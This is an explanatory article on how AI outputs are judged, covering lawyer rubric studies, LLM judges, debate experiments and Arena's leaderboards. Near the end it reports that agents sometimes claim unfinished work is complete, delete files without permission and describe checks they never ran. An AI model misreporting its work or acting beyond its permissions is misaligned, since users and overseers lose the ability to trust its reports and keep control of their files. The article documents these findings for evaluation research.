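*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lawyers judge legal work better with a rubric or by comparing two pieces of work. The study recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks came from the legal AI company Harvey and included checking a services contract for clauses that a change of ownership would trigger.

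To compare rubric scoring with pairwise comparison, the researchers needed a measure of quality that came from neither method, because each method is itself a definition of quality. They therefore created differences in quality by telling Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level of six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. For each task, a lawyer saw one output from each level, and either scored all three with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs.

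| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that one lawyer put in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order after pooling all lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A correlation of 1 means that the pooled judgements put the three levels in the intended order. The gap looks much larger in the second row because pooling magnifies small differences in accuracy. About 17 lawyers judged each task by each method. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, a majority is right only about 64% of the time. The figure of 0.908 therefore applies to the pooled judgements of many lawyers, while a single lawyer comparing two outputs contradicted the intended order about a third of the time.

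The way the researchers built the quality levels probably favoured comparison. The higher-level output was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so always picking the longer text would have been more accurate than any of the lawyers. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had Claude rewrite lower-level outputs to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these new pairs. They preferred the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the rewriting.

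If length helped the excellent output in the first test as much as it hurt that output in the second, the lawyers would prefer it about 57% of the time at equal length, halfway between the two results. On that assumption, length accounts for about two thirds of the original lead over 50%. Some of that effect may reflect real quality, since a longer memo can contain more useful analysis. The lawyers didn't score the lengthened outputs with rubrics, so we don't know how much of comparison's advantage over rubrics would remain.

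Comparison also had an advantage because all six qualities rose and fell together, so an overall impression was enough to find an output that was better in nearly every way. The rubrics, by contrast, awarded points for specific content, and outputs from different levels scored the same on about three quarters of individual criteria. Real memos more often have mixed strengths. One might have a deeper analysis while the other quotes the contract more precisely, and lawyers comparing them may disagree about which quality matters more.

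A rubric can settle in advance how much each quality of a report counts. If it gives sourcing 70% of the marks, everyone who applies it correctly will choose the heat-pump report with better sources. But somebody still has to choose the weights, and people can disagree about those.

Rubrics are also more useful than comparisons for correcting work. A law firm that knows only that its AI's memo lost a comparison can't tell what to fix. If the memo failed the criterion "identifies the change-of-ownership clause", the firm knows what is missing, and a second lawyer can check that judgement in a minute. The Allen Institute's experts rated reports on separate criteria for a similar reason.

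Whether comparison saves time depends on the number of outputs. Three outputs need either three rubric scores or three comparisons. At the lawyers' median speed, scoring ten outputs would take about 47 minutes, while comparing all 45 possible pairs would take about 86 minutes. Researchers can skip some pairs and estimate the rest with the Bradley–Terry model, but this makes the scores less certain.

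Breaking a rubric into smaller parts doesn't reliably make LLM judges more accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared several ways of prompting models to grade answers. When GPT-4.1 judged whether chatbots had complied with harmful requests, its average error was 9.8% of the scale with one plain rubric and 23.5% with a rubric split into weighted sub-criteria. On school essays, its errors were almost the same, at 13.4% and 13.6% respectively.

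Another model wrote the sub-criteria, and the researchers set the weights using artificial examples, so a checklist written by an expert might do better. Marking one item at a time did seem to help some weaker models on biology questions for which experts had listed the points an answer should contain. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%.

### Tools that check facts and run code

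Raters who can't judge an answer from their own knowledge can look up its claims or run its code. Findeis and colleagues gave LLM judges tools to do this. A model first selects the tools that suit the answers. The fact-checking tool splits each answer into claims and searches the web for each one, while the other two tools run code to test programs or check calculations. The judge receives the results before it chooses between the answers.

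| Type of answer | Judge | Right without tools | Right with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5 Turbo with a simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | ArenaHard judge | 38% | 72% |

Running the code helped greatly, but most of the gain on factual answers did not require tools. The ArenaHard prompt alone, which gives detailed instructions and asks the judge to write its own answer first, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 78%.

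On a set of 116 maths problems that GPT-4o had got wrong, judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the ArenaHard judge did better without tools. On simple programming tasks, where judges based on GPT-4 models were right more than 97% of the time without tools, adding tools reduced accuracy by up to 9 percentage points.

Findeis and colleagues also examined 30 mistakes on tasks for which they had not designed the tools. In nine, the system chose the wrong tool. For example, it checked facts when the better answer was the one that refused an unsafe request. These experiments used older models, and current ones need less help with calculations.

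Human raters can use such tools too, but how a tool presents its findings affects how well they judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence as the share of matching verdicts. They then gave people the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower.

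| Who judges | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise unaided people | 89.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people shown its evidence | 91.3% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and unaided people 71.3%. The last row implies that the evidence raised people's accuracy on these sentences to about 85%. The evidence consisted of search results and quotations, without the AI's opinion. When people also saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on the AI too much.

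As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether its raters still need the tool.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* also suggests that people need help weighing the options more than they need a recommendation. This 2026 study asked people which legal provision applied to illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, people given "evaluative" assistance had about 11 times the odds of choosing the right provision, compared with people given a conventional explanation of the AI's choice. That would, for example, raise an accuracy of 20% to about 73%. Because this figure covers only the AI's errors, it doesn't show how much the assistance helps overall.

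### Critiques and debates

Researchers have also tried using AI to find faults that people would miss. In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of other models' answers. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone, according to Jain and colleagues.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When only one model argued for an answer, using a stronger model made judges less accurate, because they agreed with it more often whether it was right or wrong. Raters of today's best models often face a harder problem, because there may be no text that settles the question.

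In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people to test debates without a hidden text. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar subject, such as the risks of "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

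In the group that saw a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In another group, a single copy of Claude argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned to it, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers conclude that debate helps people correct their beliefs, while a single adviser doesn't.

The main result is weaker than it looks because the debate group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, so the 7.6 points it gained above 50% are only about one and a half standard errors. Better evidence comes from a separate group whose accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read a debate, although this increase was not significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.118). Their accuracy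 stayed about the same when they then discussed the question with one another.

Debates had mixed effects on LLM judges that received no instructions about what to believe. They raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

A single adviser that is right only half the time is also easy to outperform. Real AI systems are right much more often, so raters can do well just by trusting them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) therefore told participants that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and compared the participants' accuracy with the AI's.

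In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 was right on 75% of these questions. People started at about 55% and reached 69% after talking to the model. Those who first read arguments for both answers reached 73%, but the difference was not significant. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

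The second study gave people far more time, paying 106 freelancers to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions after seeing GPT-4's answer. The half who also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the other half and 75% for GPT-4 alone. Research made people more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. At $17.50 per freelancer per question, the judgements cost about $89,000.

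GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old, and a newer model might give better arguments or suggestions. But it would also be right more often, which makes it harder for a rater to improve on its answers.

An AI critique can also make raters agree more without making them more accurate. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have corrected some misjudgements, or it may have drawn all four people's attention to the same issues, and four scores aren't enough to tell which.

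Judging a critique of an answer may be much easier than answering the question. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, yet 95.3% of its verdicts on critiques of other answers matched those of the much stronger GPT-5.4. This is promising, but GPT-5.4's own verdicts may be wrong. If nearly all the critiques were valid, a model could have reached high agreement by accepting every one.

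There is also some evidence that this kind of help works less well as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with four games in which a weaker system oversaw a stronger one. Debate worked best of the methods tested, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

### LLM judges and the validation circle

LLM judges are attractive mainly because they save time and money. Dev and colleagues estimate that their best one required less than a thousandth of the time and money that non-expert graders did. On school essays, its average error was 3 percentage points lower than that of three administrative assistants. On biology questions, its advantage over three research assistants was not statistically significant. Three people per test are too few to represent non-experts in general, but the savings are so large that they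 would probably remain in a better comparison.

A cheap judge can still have systematic faults. For example, Norman and colleagues found position bias in some very consistent judges. On MT-bench, the 21 judges' agreement with human verdicts, measured by kappa, was only 0.38 to 0.51.

LLM judges may also prefer answers that resemble their own. In Findeis and colleagues' programming test, the correct programs came from an existing dataset, while GPT-4 wrote the faulty ones. Without tools, judges based on OpenAI's models chose the correct program only 26–42% of the time, less often than chance. The researchers suggest that the judges favoured writing like their own, but GPT-4's programs may instead have had a neater style that any judge would have liked. Adding faulty programs by people and correct ones by GPT-4 would help distinguish these explanations.

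Developers usually check an LLM judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. This is circular, because the judge is supposed to make up for people's mistakes, but the test counts it as wrong whenever it avoids one.

Suppose that raters pick the better answer in 77 of 100 pairs. A perfect judge agrees with them on only those 77. A second judge picks the better answer in 70 of the 77 but repeats the raters' mistake in 18 of the other 23, so it is right on 75 pairs and agrees with the raters on 88. A developer who chose the judge with the higher agreement would choose the worse one. Training a judge on human votes makes this more likely, because it rewards the judge for repeating common mistakes.

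Norman and colleagues' results show how little agreement with people may reveal about a judge's ability to find the correct answer:

| Judge | Agrees with people on MT-bench | Picks the correct answer on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |

The four judges score almost equally well on MT-bench, but two of them are far better at recognising correct answers. Human mistakes and differences in taste may limit how high any judge can score on MT-bench. Its questions may also be too easy to separate strong judges from weaker ones, so we can't tell from the table how much of the similarity in scores is due to the human verdicts.

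Checking judgements against experts' verdicts sets a higher standard, but that standard is still human judgement. Dev and colleagues treated expert grades as the truth, so they could show that an LLM judge came closer to the experts than non-experts did, but not that it graded better than the experts.

To show that a judge is more accurate than human raters, researchers need a source of correct answers other than the raters themselves. Findeis and colleagues planted the errors in their factual answers, so they could tell that their best judges (about 81% accurate) did better than the non-expert raters (76.8%, excluding ties). If they had used the raters' votes as the answer key, a judge that found every planted error would have scored only 76.8%.

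Researchers can plant only the kinds of error they think of, so a judge that finds altered dates may still miss a subtle flaw in an argument. Later events can reveal mistakes that nobody planted, but they are often a poor guide to quality. Yang and colleagues decided against using court results because a strong legal brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law is clearly on its side.

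## What preference leaderboards measure as models improve

Most Arena visitors vote without a rubric, a fact-checking tool or an answer key. In 2023 many could still tell models apart, because often only one of the two chatbots made sense. Critics argue that this kind of voting works less well as models improve, until a high rank is no longer good evidence that a model is capable.

*GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a 2024 post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects, contains an early form of the argument. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, had just reached Arena's top three. Lambert read through its battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributed its success to its lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing too many requests. He concluded that Arena couldn't show which models solve the hardest tasks. He gave no counts, but GPT-4o mini fell several places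 once LMSYS corrected for style, which supports part of his explanation.

In full, the argument has four steps:

1. On a growing share of prompts, the best models differ only in ways that voters can't check.
2. On those prompts, voters guess or go by visible features such as length.
3. More votes cancel out the guesses, but not a preference that many voters share.
4. A model's rank therefore depends less and less on its capability.

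### Differences that voters can't check

Arena's fact-checks show how much a typical voter leaves unchecked. In July 2026, Arena reported on about 130,000 text battles in which AI systems had looked up the claims in both answers. Answers contained five checkable claims on average, so a careful voter would have to look up about ten per battle. Overall, 87% of the claims were true. If errors fell at random, half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵ = 0.50), but errors probably cluster in particular answers, which would lower that share.

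People are also giving models larger tasks. In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Mode, in which a model carries out a whole task using tools such as web search and a command line. In one week, its agents wrote 40.3 million lines of code, or roughly 1,000 per coding session. Few users will read that much code, though many will run the program.

But neither figure shows that differences voters can't check are becoming more common on the main leaderboard. Visitors write their own prompts, and someone who wants a packing list doesn't ask a harder question because models have improved. In 2025, only about 5.5% of Arena's prompts counted as expert-level. When both models write a good packing list, the voter hasn't missed anything. A leader of Meta's Llama alignment work, quoted in Interconnects, said in 2024 that models were now so good that it was hard to find prompts that broke them. Leads would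 shrink in that case too, but only because the prompts no longer brought out differences between models.

Some products that are hard to build are also easy to check by using them. In November 2026, Arena reported an experiment in which AI agents used applications built by a model and scored them, and the model was then trained on those scores. The model gained 50 points on Arena's scale, equivalent to winning 57% of votes against the version before this training. If those points came from human votes, people must prefer applications that work, or some quality closely tied to whether they work.

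### What voters do instead

The style studies provide good support for the claim that voters fall back on guesses and visible features. In particular, voters choosing between equally strong models favour longer answers.

Voters who can't check an answer can still use its visible features as clues to its quality. A voter who can't follow a proof may notice that one version contradicts itself, or that one answer admits a gap the other ignores. If such clues point to the better answer more often than not, votes on prompts whose answers voters can't check still carry some information about capability. Developers can make these clues less useful over time by training a model to write consistent and confident explanations whether or not they are right.

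### The argument in numbers

Suppose a model wins 70% of votes against a weaker rival on prompts where voters can check the answers. If voters can't check the answers to 20% of prompts and vote at random on those, the model wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% of all votes, a lead of about 115 Elo points. If they can't check the answers to 80% of prompts, it wins 54% and leads by about 28 points, even though its true advantage is the same.

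The table also covers two cases in which voters lean one way on the uncheckable prompts. All the numbers are invented.

| Share of prompts voters can't check | Lead if they guess | Lead if they favour the rival 60–40 | Lead if they favour the better model 60–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 115 | 100 | 131 |
| 40% | 85 | 56 | 115 |
| 60% | 56 | 14 | 100 |
| 80% | 28 | −28 | 85 |

If voters only guess on the prompts they can't check, the better model stays ahead however many such prompts there are, but its lead takes more votes to confirm. By the sampling formula used earlier for close answers, detecting a 66% share takes about 100 direct votes, and detecting a 54% share takes about 1,600. Arena can collect that many, so guesses alone don't put the wrong model first.

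A preference that voters share can put the weaker model first. If they favour that model 60–40 on prompts whose answers they can't check, it takes first place once those prompts make up more than two thirds of the total. Collecting more votes then only makes the wrong order look more certain.

The more prompts voters can't check, the weaker this preference can be and still put the rival ahead. When voters can't check 80% of prompts, the rival wins overall if they favour it by more than 55–45 on those prompts. When they can't check half, it needs more than 70–30. When they can't check 20%, the better model wins 56% of all votes even if it loses every uncheckable prompt. A preference for long answers that was harmless when comparing models in 2023 could therefore decide the ranking of later models without growing any stronger.

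But a shared taste changes the ranking only if the models differ in the feature that people like. If every leading laboratory has trained its model to write long, cheerful answers with headings, none gains an advantage, and voters must guess again. Style control also removes some of the advantage from length and layout. The argument is most convincing for features that vary between leading models and that no correction covers, such as invented statistics.

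The conclusion therefore depends on the share of prompts on which voters can't see the difference that matters, and on how strongly they favour one model on those prompts. Researchers could estimate both by drawing a random sample of battles and giving specialists enough time to find out which answer was better. In the 2024 check, two graduate students judged 160 battles this way, but the battles involved one strong model and two much weaker ones.

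### Votes on models that never changed

If voters were becoming worse at telling models apart, their votes on the same two models should drift towards an even split. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for this drift in 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only votes in which neither model could have changed. Some of the models were dated versions that the developer had promised not to alter, such as gpt-4-0613, and the others had published weights. The researchers left out 23 names, such as gemini-pro, because the model behind the name could change from month to month.

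The analysis compared votes on each pair of models only with votes on the same pair at other dates, so any change had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

| Votes on the same pair | Average share | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
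| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model wins, among votes with a winner | 66.7% | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

Voters chose "both are bad" more and more often, but those who picked a winner in 2024 chose the stronger model as often in August as in January. The rise in "both are bad" votes also appears without the regression. Fourteen model pairs had at least 50 votes in each period, mid-2023 and 2024, and the share of these votes rose for every pair, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

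The rise remained when Chen and colleagues tested other explanations. Visitors might have begun to ask harder questions, but the rise was still 1.63 points a month after they accounted for language, code, mathematics and seven measures of difficulty, and 1.30 on easy English prompts with a single question. A developer might also have changed a model's hidden instructions or its limit on answer length without changing the model, so they looked at models whose answers had stayed about the same length. There the rise was 1.16 points a month. Changes to Arena's website didn't explain the rise either. The data contain no prompt texts, so nobody can rule out that prompts became harder in ways the labels miss.

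Individual voters seem to have become stricter. Among 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, but this estimate comes from only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68. Voters are identified by network address, so some "voters" are probably several people sharing a home or office.

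Visitors who first voted in 2024 were also more likely to reject both answers than those who first voted in 2023, when judging the same two models. The rejection rate rose by 1.25 points for each month later that a visitor first voted. But seeing a strong model in one battle didn't make voters harsher in the next.

Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rise as AI in general improves. Their data fit this explanation, but the average quality of Arena's models rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over the same months would fit equally well. The votes also can't show whether people demanded better answers or just noticed more faults in them.

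**Removing the drift.** Of 18 models with many votes, 17 would have appeared to get worse by this measure, though none had changed. To correct for this, the researchers estimated how much harsher votes had become each month on all pairs that didn't include a given model, then subtracted that amount from the votes on pairs that did. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, although three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

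By keeping a few unchanged models in its battles, a site's operators can tell whether lower ratings mean that voters have become stricter or that a product has become worse. This wouldn't correct for a shared preference for long answers, because that preference would also affect votes on the unchanged models.

### What the steady share tells us

The flat line for 2024 is evidence that voters' ability to choose didn't fall rapidly. Chen and colleagues estimate, with 95% confidence, that the stronger model's share changed by at most 1.9 points in either direction over those 7.4 months. In the invented example above, raising the uncheckable share of prompts by 10 points lowers the better model's share by 2 points. If real votes behave like the example, the uncheckable share for these models can't have grown by much more than 10 points.

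The 2023 result is less reassuring. The stronger model's share fell during the first months, to a low of 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December onwards it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. However, only 8% of the votes date from 2023, and the early ones covered few models.

The stronger model's share of wins could also stay steady while voters get somewhat worse at choosing between models. As Chen and colleagues point out, stricter voters change which comparisons end with a winner. Suppose that voters pick a winner in 70 of 100 comparisons and choose the stronger model in two thirds of those. They then become stricter and mark 14 of the 70 as "both are bad". If their choices in those 14 had been random, removing them would raise the stronger model's share from 66.7% to 70.8%. A share that stayed at 66.7% would then mean that voters had become worse at the remaining choices.

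A larger problem is that the researchers used the votes to define "stronger", by fitting Bradley–Terry ratings. They checked that the result held when they calculated ratings from one set of weeks and tested them on the others, which guards against random errors but not against a preference that voters had every week. If voters always favoured confident answers, the more confident model would count as stronger and would win a steady share of votes.

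Chen and colleagues also followed old models whose mistakes stayed the same, so their study doesn't test the critics' argument that new models' mistakes are harder to see. A 66.7% share corresponds to a lead of about 120 points, far more than the 34 points that now separate the first and fifteenth text models. The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether voters can still tell today's leading models apart.

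Stricter voters can shrink a model's lead even if they are just as able to pick the better answer. Chen and colleagues counted "both are bad" as half a win for each model when calculating ratings. If 70 of 100 votes are decisive and the stronger model wins two thirds of them, its lead is about 83 points. If only 56 are decisive and it wins the same share, its lead is about 66. A narrowing gap at the top of a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that voters can no longer tell the models apart.

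### Satisfaction or capability

One defence of Arena is that its leaderboard only has to show what people like, not how capable the models are. If so, a vote for the friendlier answer isn't a mistake, and the ranking stays valid however hard the questions become. Arena partly takes this view, writing that "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do" because a chatbot has to communicate well.

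For many requests the defence is right. A woman who asks for a wedding toast, or for a gentler version of an email to her brother, can judge the result better than any expert.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, the AI sceptics Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical questions, instead of how models perform in long tasks with real consequences. They also hold that human-level machine intelligence is mathematically impossible, but their point about leaderboards doesn't depend on that. Their evidence is limited because they rely on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which shows how companies can fit their models to Arena but not how often the persuasive answer is wrong.

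A better answer to the defence is that faults people can't see at first make the votes a worse measure of satisfaction as well as of capability, if what matters is how satisfied people are once they know how an answer turned out. The man with high blood pressure may vote for the friendly reply that says he can take ibuprofen, and be satisfied with it that evening. He will be less satisfied when his pharmacist explains what the reply left out, but Arena records only his first judgement.

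The scores also don't measure how satisfied people are when they vote, because they record only which answer people liked more. Chen and colleagues report that the average rating of the models in Arena's battles rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024, so a typical model from the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against one from the beginning. Yet the share of visitors who rejected both answers barely changed, from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end.

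The researchers suggest asking voters in every battle which answer is better and whether each answer is acceptable. They would report acceptability both with and without a correction. The corrected figure would use the unchanged models to hold the standard fixed and show whether a product has improved. The uncorrected figure would measure satisfaction, which should reflect that people's needs may really have grown.

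Even if this defence holds, it supports a narrower claim than the one Arena makes. When Arena announced $150 million of new investment in early 2026, it said that AI laboratories trust it as a "gold-standard for evaluating real-world model performance". Someone choosing a model to review contracts or write software will take that to mean higher-ranked models do the work better.

### Arena scores beside other measures

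Arena's fact-checks come closest to testing this directly. The system extracts the claims that a web search could settle, and search agents estimate the probability that each one is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the battle on factuality. An answer with no checkable claims can't lose, because it ties with a truthful answer and beats a false one. By default, the combined ranking gives factuality a weight of 25% and votes 75%, but readers can change this.

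Across models, preference and factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation, and Arena calls them "largely orthogonal". It found that people generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual. Preference scores rose over time for nearly every company, but only OpenAI's flagship models also became steadily more factual. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, although its later models had higher preference scores.

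These results support the critics on factual accuracy, since a company's models can rise in people's votes for a year without making fewer false statements. But the results don't show that votes are unrelated to overall capability. Newer models may have improved at planning, writing or programming, which the fact-checks hardly measure.

The factuality score also has limitations. It averages over claims, so one dangerous error among nine harmless truths lowers the score no more than a wrong date would. It also doesn't penalise omissions, so the friendly reply about ibuprofen could score perfectly because it leaves out a warning but says nothing false.

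A fuller test would compare Arena scores with results on benchmarks that have answer keys, separately for each generation of models. If the argument is right, the correlation between the two should fall over time. The data exist. Arena released the complete history of its leaderboards in April 2026, and Epoch AI publishes an index that combines results from many benchmarks. But nobody seems to have published how the correlation has changed.

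Correlations shrink when the models in a group are close in capability, so even a clear fall would not necessarily mean that voters had become worse judges. Suppose Arena's scores equal true capability plus an error with a standard deviation of 20 points. Among models whose capability has a standard deviation of 100 points, the correlation between score and capability is 100 / √(100² + 20²), or 0.98. Among leading models, whose capability has a standard deviation of only 15 points, it is 15 / √(15² + 20²), or 0.60, even though voters judge both groups equally well. To show that voters' judgement has become worse, researchers would have to compare groups of models with the same spread of capability.

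Preference scores and task performance can still diverge for individual models. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Fable 5 in June. On an Arena text leaderboard, Fable 5 had 1506 points and Opus 4.6 had 1505, which means that voters were almost evenly split between them. But in the Center for AI Safety's test on freelance projects, Fable 5 matched the paid professional almost twice as often as Opus 4.8 did, and Opus 4.8 is a later version than Opus 4.6.

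The argument predicts this, but there is another explanation. Freelance projects in architecture or video are far harder than most of what visitors type, so the two models may be equally good at ordinary requests. The vote would then be a fair result for those requests but a poor guide for harder work.

### Arena's measures for agents

In 2026 Arena began to publish rankings that don't rely on a choice between two answers. To explain why it added factuality, Arena wrote that "some aspects of model quality are difficult for humans to evaluate". It also wrote that people increasingly trust models on subjects they don't know, and that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts.

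The largest change is in Agent Mode. Arena assigns a model to each session at random, measures how the session goes and compares the model's average result with the average across all models. Random assignment prevents a model from doing well just because it attracts easier tasks. Arena's (2026) 13 August ranking put Claude Opus 5 first, with a net improvement of 12.19% over the average across all models. The ranking was based on 1.79 million sessions for 49 models.

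When the ranking began, it combined five signals:

| Signal | What Arena measures | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final press of an approve or disapprove button | User |
| Praise or complaint | Whether praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages | User |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the fix after correcting the agent | User |
| Bash recovery | How many commands the agent needs to recover from a failed one | Error messages |
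| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Session record |

Three of the five come from the user's own opinion. In some ways this is better evidence than a quick vote, because the user has a real task, spends longer on it and can open the finished file. But a user who receives a budget with one wrong formula will probably press "approve". Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "Bluffing", and a user who is fooled by this will approve the work.

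The other two signals don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they measure only a small part of the work. An agent can run every command without an error and still analyse the wrong data. Tool hallucination covers only invented tools, not invented facts or sources.

Users approve or reject a single result rather than choosing between two, so approval rates may drift as "both are bad" votes did. Suppose approval of the same quality of work falls by 1.7 points a month. If one model's sessions took place three months later on average than those of an equally good model, it would look about 5 points worse. Arena reduces this problem by giving recent sessions more weight. It could also measure the drift and subtract it by keeping a few unchanged models in the rotation.

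The agent rankings show a wider gap between the leading models than text votes do. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the next model by 107 points, while the top two on the text leaderboard were 7 points apart on the same day. The two scales may not be comparable, since the index isn't a count of wins. On task completion alone, Fable 5.2 was second, 8 points behind the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, so its overall lead must come mostly from the other signals on the page, which were praise versus complaint, steerability and the reliability of the agent's commands. Fable 5.2 also took an hour and cost $33 on a typical task, compared with 26 minutes and about $9 for the model in second place on the index.

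Arena is still changing how it calculates its agent rankings. In October, it revised how it scores failed commands and renamed that signal, and in November it updated the ranking method again. A model's rise or fall across those dates may therefore result from the changes in method.

The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced in October 2026, comes closest to measuring what voters can't see. It tracks how often agents take actions without permission, attribute things to the wrong source or claim to have finished work that they haven't. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. But Arena reported that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or described checks they had never performed.

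A user who reads "all tests passed" has little reason to doubt it, and may reward the agent for its thoroughness. That claim can be verified from the session record, which contains the commands the agent ran. There is no such record for a mistaken legal conclusion or a missing medical warning, so someone with the right knowledge has to notice the error. If a language model does this instead, its judgements have to be validated too. In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did.
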